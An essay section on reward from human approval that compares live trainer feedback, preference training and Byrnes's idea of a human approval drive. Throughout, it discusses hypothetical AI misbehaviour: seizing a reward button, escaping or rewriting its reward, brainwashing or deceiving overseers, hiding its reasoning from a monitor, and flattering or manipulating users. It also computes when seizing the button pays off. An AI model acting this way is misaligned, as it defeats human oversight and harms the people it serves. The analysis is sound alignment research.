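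Silver and Sutton object to preference training because the judge rates an action before seeing its results. For example, an expert reads a health assistant's advice and calls it good although nobody has followed it yet. They call this prejudgement and think it limits performance, since an agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to, and these can come from people. A user who reports that a cake was tasty gives a recipe assistant better information than an expert who has only read the recipe.

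Both live and offline reward can be either prejudged or grounded. A TAMER trainer is supposed to think ahead for the agent, so her reward is a prejudgement even though it arrives within a second or so. Someone who winces when an agent crashes is responding to a consequence, so that live reward is grounded. Offline judgements could be grounded too if, for example, people ate two cakes and then compared them.

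Enjoying a cake is also different from approving of the cook. An agent that learns from reports of tasty cakes has something closer to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward than to his Approval Reward, because it is rewarded when people enjoy the cake, even if they don't know who baked it.

In Silver and Sutton's plan, a neural network computes the agent's reward from signals that suit the user's goal, such as exam results for someone learning Spanish, and the user's satisfaction adjusts the network. If he dislikes how the agent goes about raising his marks, his feedback changes what it pursues. Silver and Sutton say this would let people correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error, though they don't claim it guarantees a good result. Byrnes objects that some mistakes can't be corrected this way. If an agent has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its own reward function, people's disapproval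 comes too late to change what it pursues.

Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, "but human interaction is part of its experience". Elsewhere they point out that animals communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. A dog therefore hears "good boy" as a sound, and something in the dog has to make that sound rewarding. The buttons in TAMER and COACH skip this step, because a press reaches the program as a number it already treats as feedback.

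The approval-drive hypothesis is a claim about why approval counts as reward. Training with a reward button can show how approval affects a learner once it counts as reward, but not why it counts. Cui and colleagues' system, which learned to interpret people's faces, includes a version of the step from approval to reward, but it had to learn from data what reward value to give a smile.

### The reward button

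Byrnes thinks that live reward would give a capable agent the wrong kind of motivation. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he imagines a future AI that learns by reinforcement and plans with a model of the world, as he thinks the human brain does. Its developers connect its reward function to a physical button on a wall, then let it watch on video while someone presses the button a few times. The AI sees that each press reliably comes just before the reward, so its learning algorithm credits the press, and the AI comes to want more presses. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug, which people crave after trying it but not after merely hearing about it.

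The developers can then offer to press the reward button in exchange for almost anything. In one of Byrnes's examples, they give the AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. They wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, which gives lawyers and accountants time to look for fraud. This arrangement doesn't require the AI to care about its developers or the developers to understand its methods.

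The arrangement lasts until the AI can get button presses in some other way. It might trick people into pressing the button, build a robot to press it, or take control of it and get rid of anyone who could interfere. Byrnes doesn't think the AI would need millions of rewards to learn to plan like this. Similarly, someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can find her way back, even if she has to book a table and work out a new bus route.

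Whether it pays to seize the button depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that an agent that cooperates gets a press worth 1 on every tenth step. An attempt to seize the button takes 20 steps without reward and succeeds with probability *q*. After a success the agent gets a press on every step, and after a failure it never gets another. Cooperating has a discounted value of γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰), and the attempt has a value of *q*γ²⁰/(1 − γ), so the agent does better to make the attempt if

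$$q > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^{11}\,(1-\gamma^{10})}$$

With γ at 0.99, the agent should not cooperate if it has at least a 12% chance of success. With γ at 0.9 it needs a 49% chance, and with γ at 0.7 it should cooperate even if it is certain to succeed. The argument therefore doesn't apply to TAMER, whose γ is 0, or COACH, which doesn't plan.

However, a low discount factor might not protect people from the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind. He doubts that brains add up discounted rewards. In his account, a man sets off for the sweet shop because the idea of eating sweets appeals to him now, and any idea that appeals now can start a long plan. An AI that worked this way could begin a long campaign for the button because the thought of the press at the end appealed to it.

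Byrnes also considers ways to secure the reward, quoting a suggestion from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to replace the button with secret strings of numbers that the AI can't forge. The next string would always be worth 99% of the value still available to the AI, so it would have little reason to gamble for more. In Bostrom's figures, an AI that cooperates has more than a 99% chance of getting the next string and can expect more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. An AI that rebels has at most a 98% chance, so it can expect at most 0.98 if losing one string ends the supply. The margin is tiny, and the AI would also have to trust its operators to hand over the strings. Byrnes considers such schemes only slightly better than a button on a wall.

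Hiding the reward button would remove the obvious target for the AI to pursue. The developers could pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and restart the AI with the reward attached to the act of sending, so it would never see anyone press a button or frown. Byrnes suggests that sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself, as food does to someone hungry, though he still expects such an AI to try to escape and gain power. This is close to preference training, in which a chatbot never sees anyone react to its score. With the button hidden, the reward also stops resembling approval, because the AI gets no sign that anyone is pleased.

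### Whether the agent wants the reward

Alex Turner, another researcher on AI alignment, had already given reasons to doubt that an agent would want the button. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. In COACH's update rule, and in the policy-gradient methods that developers use on language models, reward is a multiplier that determines how much the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the action. The agent doesn't have to perceive the reward.

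Turner's example is an agent that gets reward for putting rubbish away. Reward strengthens the computations that led it to the rubbish, and those computations probably respond to rubbish, so the agent should come to aim at getting rubbish into the bin. Suppose it then learns of a button that delivers unlimited reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, so it declines, by the same reasoning people use when they refuse to try heroin.

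If Turner is right, an agent trained with praise doesn't necessarily want praise. The same could be true of people. Byrnes describes a man called Bob whose friends and favourite celebrities all love wine. Bob takes up wine because their approval is rewarding, and he becomes a proud connoisseur. By then he may want good wine for its own sake, even though an approval drive gave him the taste for it. An approval drive can therefore produce many desires for things other than approval, and live reward could reproduce that part of human psychology without producing an agent that wants to be liked.

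Byrnes accepts much of this. He too gives the example of someone who never smokes because she doesn't want to become addicted, and he doesn't expect an agent to want the reward signal as such. An AI that wanted button presses might not want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, since that would spoil the thing it cares about. But he thinks a learner comes to want whatever reliably comes just before reward, and a press the AI can see fits that description better than the varied good deeds that earned it.

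He also argues that an agent in training can't protect its original goals the way the non-smoker does. Trainers make mistakes, so they will reward many bad actions that look good, and a clever agent will notice that reward depends on how its actions look. Turner's agent can decline to press a button it has never tried, but an agent can't stop undeserved praise from changing it. This reply is strong when trainers are easy to fool, but weaker when the task is simple enough for them to judge correctly.

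The type of algorithm matters too. Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly. Byrnes is concerned with agents that estimate how good each plan is and pick the best. TAMER is a very simple version of such an agent, because it picks the action with the highest predicted human reward. Predicted reward is therefore its target by design, even if Turner's argument holds for COACH. But TAMER does not aim for the press itself, which only corrects its predictions.

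One reader doubted even the simple case of the button on the wall, arguing that a clever AI might treat its craving as foreign and remove it, just as human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have other drives, whereas the developers in his example switch off every drive except the one for the button. The button-seeker differs from ordinary people in the same way. People also want food, rest, company and the satisfaction of curiosity, which limits what they will do for approval, while an agent that learns only from a trainer's signals has no competing reward.

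### Reward that responds to thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outwardly visible things, such as what the learner does and the state of the world. A trainer's button press is behaviourist because she can respond only to what she sees. A reward model's score is too, because it depends only on the text. He thinks Approval Reward is different because it depends on what a person is thinking, including what they imagine others would think of them.

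Suppose a boy can tidy his room, which takes 0.5 in effort, or push everything under the bed, which takes 0.1. His mother's praise is worth 1. If he hides the mess, there is a 10% chance that she will look under the bed and give him a scolding worth −1 instead. Tidying earns him 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Hiding the mess earns him 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average, so with a behaviourist reward he learns to hide it.

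Now suppose he also has an inborn penalty of 0.5 for picturing his mother's face as he hides the toys. Hiding them then earns only 0.2, or 0.4 if she never looks under the bed, and both are less than he gets from tidying. Without the inborn penalty, a mother who checked more than one time in five could also make tidying the better choice, but only for as long as the boy expected her to keep checking.

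In Byrnes's view, a robot that someone secretly rewards for following rules would learn something like a desire for people to notice it following rules, and would have no reason to follow them when nobody would notice. He adds that behaviourist reward lets the learner's thoughts drift. An agent rewarded for stating what it believes will earn the same reward for stating what it 95% believes, and later what it 90% believes, as long as nobody can see the difference.

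Byrnes imagines someone secretly offering a mathematician a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and letting her take full credit. He expects that some mathematicians would accept but many would refuse, because admiration under false pretences doesn't appeal to them. Admirers would behave the same way whether or not she had solved the problem herself, so a behaviourist reward couldn't produce this reluctance. Nobody has tested how many mathematicians would refuse, but most people probably know someone who would.

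Developers might try to reward a language model's thoughts directly by reading its written reasoning, but once they reward or punish that reasoning, it becomes another visible behaviour. The loan-review model in the MONA experiments learned to hide its reasoning under such a penalty. Byrnes has in mind a reward function that inspects the agent's internal representations, an approach he says would be quite unlike existing work on reinforcement learning.

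People can also game a reward that responds to thoughts. If the reward penalizes uncomfortable thoughts, they have a reason to avoid them, and the boy may persuade himself that toys belong under the bed. Byrnes similarly describes people learning not to notice suffering because sympathy makes noticing it feel bad. A thought-based reward therefore discourages some deception of others but may encourage self-deception.

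### Pleasing people now or later

Byrnes asks in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) what a very capable AI would do if it pursued people's approval ruthlessly. In his example, developers ask it for a plan to make later AIs safe. If its goal is to please them with its answer in the short term, it will try to convince them whether or not the plan is correct. Experts already disagree about such plans, so some of them must find incorrect plans convincing. If its goal is to please them in the long term, Byrnes expects it to try to take control and brainwash people into being pleased.

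His two cases correspond roughly to a discount factor near 0 and one near 1, and the evidence is much stronger for the first. The GPT-4o update and Williams and colleagues' experiments both support the claim that systems can learn to flatter people when training rewards immediate approval. The brainwashing case assumes an AI with enormous power and no competing motives. For a chatbot without such power, long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than immediate approval, because users can come to regret flattery. A milder form of the brainwashing problem has already occurred in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where a model learned to talk users out of booking a ticket, changing their wishes to suit the reward.

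Byrnes also doubts that praise from a real person would teach an AI to be honest. He imagines a supervisor called Hugh whose approval the AI wants. Hugh won't always be approving of honesty, but he will always be expressing approval, so the AI is likely to learn to come across well to him. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because how the AI comes across affects Hugh's reaction immediately. The speed of live reward, which seemed to help in the example of the child with a drawing, makes this problem worse.

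Byrnes therefore prefers that the learner start with a desire of its own and come to take pride in it. A child who loves understanding things may grow to admire people who explain them clearly, and then to think of herself as that kind of person. Byrnes believes this is how he came to care so much about honesty. He still wants real people's approval to play a part, because it brings some respect for what they want, though it also brings a temptation to flatter them.

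Humans have the same temptations, and their limited power may be part of what restrains them. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI powerful enough to be sure that nobody could catch it might never picture this. But he says he also worries about lies that nobody would mind, and doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his idea of himself as honest. This is one person's introspection, and other people may be honest for less flattering reasons.

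### A judge with nobody present

The strongest argument that preference training models the human drive for approval is that both work with nobody watching. A person can feel proud of her honesty when she is alone, and a reward model can score a chatbot's text without a human present. The reward model extends past human judgements to new cases, much as a woman might imagine what her late grandmother would have said about her new haircut. Neither the woman nor the chatbot can charm the judge into a better verdict, although the chatbot can find text that the reward model scores too highly.

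However, live training can also produce a model of the judge. TAMER learns one from a trainer's button presses, and GUIDE trains a model to give feedback after the trainer stops. Live reward can therefore leave the learner with something like an imagined audience.

The reward model is also in the wrong place to model an approval drive, because it is normally a separate program that scores a response after the chatbot has written it. The chatbot doesn't use it in ordinary operation. Even when developers use a reward model to choose between drafts, a separate program makes the choice. A person imagines her audience's reaction in her own head while she is deciding what to do. TAMER's predictor is closer to this, because the agent uses it to compare actions before taking one.

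TAMER's predictions guide the agent's choices, but the agent learns only from the trainer's real feedback. In Byrnes's account, imagined approval is a real reward that shapes what a person wants. A reward model's score has this effect on a chatbot, changing its policy while no human is watching. Each method therefore captures a different half of the imagined audience, since TAMER predicts the judge's response before acting and preference training makes a substitute judge's response rewarding.

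Knox and Stone came close to combining the halves when they used TAMER's learned models as the reward for new agents. The agents that gave heavy weight to future reward went round in circles, collecting predicted praise. Someone who found imagined praise as rewarding as real praise might do much the same by daydreaming about applause. Byrnes holds that imagined approval is weaker than real approval, which would help explain why most people still seek out friends. He mentions people who write stories in which a favourite fictional hero compliments them, but he thinks they are rare.

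Chatbots sometimes behave as if they wanted people to like them, but this doesn't show that preference training has given them an approval drive. They first learned to continue text written by humans, most of whom care what others think, and Byrnes expects language models to pick up some of the same habits from that text, whatever rewards they get later. Researchers would have to compare a model before and after preference training to find out what the training adds, and even a clear difference in behaviour wouldn't show whether the model wanted approval or had learned a style that people like.

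### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, proposed an agent that chooses its actions by predicting a judge's opinion. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, available on Arbital, an agent called Arthur takes the action that his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can predict the ratings. Another Arbital essay contrasts this agent with two others, one that does what the user would tell it to do and one that does what the user would prefer.

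Christiano argues that Arthur, an agent that chooses the actions it expects Hugh to rate most highly, could become much cleverer than Hugh. Arthur might make billions of small decisions each second, and the ratings would reflect what Hugh would say if he could think hard about each one with powerful computers, many assistants and plenty of time. Christiano also hopes that mistakes would do limited harm, because even a crude model of people is enough to predict that Hugh wouldn't approve of Arthur killing him.

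TAMER, which Knox and Stone built six years earlier, follows almost the same rule, but it predicts the opinion of someone who had a second or so to press a key, whereas Arthur predicts the opinion of someone who has thought the matter through. Christiano would also let Hugh use hindsight, which is risky if Arthur can affect what Hugh sees.

Critics have questioned whether such an agent would be less single-minded than others. IssaRice collects several of their doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One is that an agent that always takes the highest-rated action is still maximising a score. A defender could answer that Hugh would disapprove of relentless maximising, so a true approval-directed agent wouldn't do it. But then somebody has to specify what the agent does instead, and the critics haven't seen a specification that clearly avoids the same problems.

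Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods for building such agents but thinks people show how the basic idea could work. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he borrows a distinction from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, about when the judge evaluates a plan. If the agent wants a high rating afterwards from its judge, Hugh, a plan to brainwash him looks excellent, because the brainwashed Hugh will rate it highly. If the agent goes by what Hugh thinks now, the same plan looks terrible, because Hugh doesn't want to be brainwashed.

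Byrnes thinks pride depends on the judge's present opinion. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, and the real Hugh would be pleased. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, and the plan feels bad. Alex may still go ahead if he has strong enough reasons, so Hugh's imagined reaction is one influence among several.

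Live reward is a judgement that a real person makes after the event, and an agent that plans ahead can influence that person. The reward button exposes this weakness. TAMER's predictor is more like the Hugh in Alex's head, because it reflects what the trainer has approved of so far. But it evaluates single actions and does not represent the trainer as someone who could object to a trick.

Byrnes repeats two problems that Demski identified. First, no human could inspect every plan the AI considers, so the AI needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may differ from the real Hugh when it matters. Second, Hugh's knowledge is limited, so if the AI is considering "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, Hugh has no opinion to predict. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve either problem.

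People's imagined judges have the same limits. Someone who models herself on Jesus can't ask him to check her work in string theory. Byrnes replied to a reader that such a judge can still influence her conduct as a physicist, such as her honesty about her results. The same reader pointed out that nothing corrects an imagined judge who is wrong. Byrnes claimed only that this kind of pride exists, so he didn't need to answer the objection, but it does favour live reward. A TAMER trainer can correct the agent's picture of her with her next press, whereas a reward model improves only when developers collect new comparisons. Someone who never met the people whose approval she imagined would be in the same position as the reward model.

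Alex also cares especially about Hugh's opinion because he admires him. An AI might come to care about the wrong people's approval or, as another reader suggested, the approval of other AIs. Byrnes thinks developers could control this with a program that recognises the right people on video. He notes that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

### Live reward, preference training and the human drive

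The table compares the methods with the human drive. There is little evidence about how imagined judges affect people, so the entry for imagined judges in the last column is based on Byrnes's hypothesis.

| | Live human reward | Offline preference training | Human approval drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A trainer or user who responds to what the agent does, usually through a channel that the program already treats as feedback | A reward model that developers fit to many people's comparisons, and sometimes to judgements by AI | A person's beliefs about what others think of her, with inborn or learned machinery that makes good opinions rewarding |
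| Timing | Seconds after an action in TAMER and COACH, minutes in Cobot | After a finished response, using judgements that people made earlier | While others respond, before acting when she imagines their response, and long afterwards in memory |
| Dependence on the learner's progress | Strong, since trainers compare an action with earlier behaviour and their praise fades | None while the reward model stays the same, though new rounds can bring new standards | Probably strong, since people expect more of someone who has done well before |
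| Learner's power over the signal | The agent can show the trainer its progress or learn to collect praise in loops, and a more capable agent might manipulate the trainer or seize the button | The agent can find text that the reward model overrates but can't influence the judges during the round | She can impress, ask, flatter, deceive or find new friends, although deceit may make the approval less rewarding |
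| Persistence after training | TAMER keeps its model of the trainer, and COACH keeps only its policy | The policy remains, and the chatbot no longer gets the reward model's scores | No clear end to training, and the wish for approval can last for life |
| Response to imagined judges | TAMER predicts the trainer's response before it acts but gets no reward from the prediction, and COACH has no equivalent | A substitute judge supplies reward with nobody present, but the chatbot needn't imagine anyone | Imagined approval is itself rewarding, though less so than real approval |
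| Selectivity about whose approval counts | The designer decides whose signals count, and Cobot learned a separate policy for each user | Developers choose the annotators and usually pool their judgements | Depends on whom she likes, admires or considers important, and changes as her relationships change |
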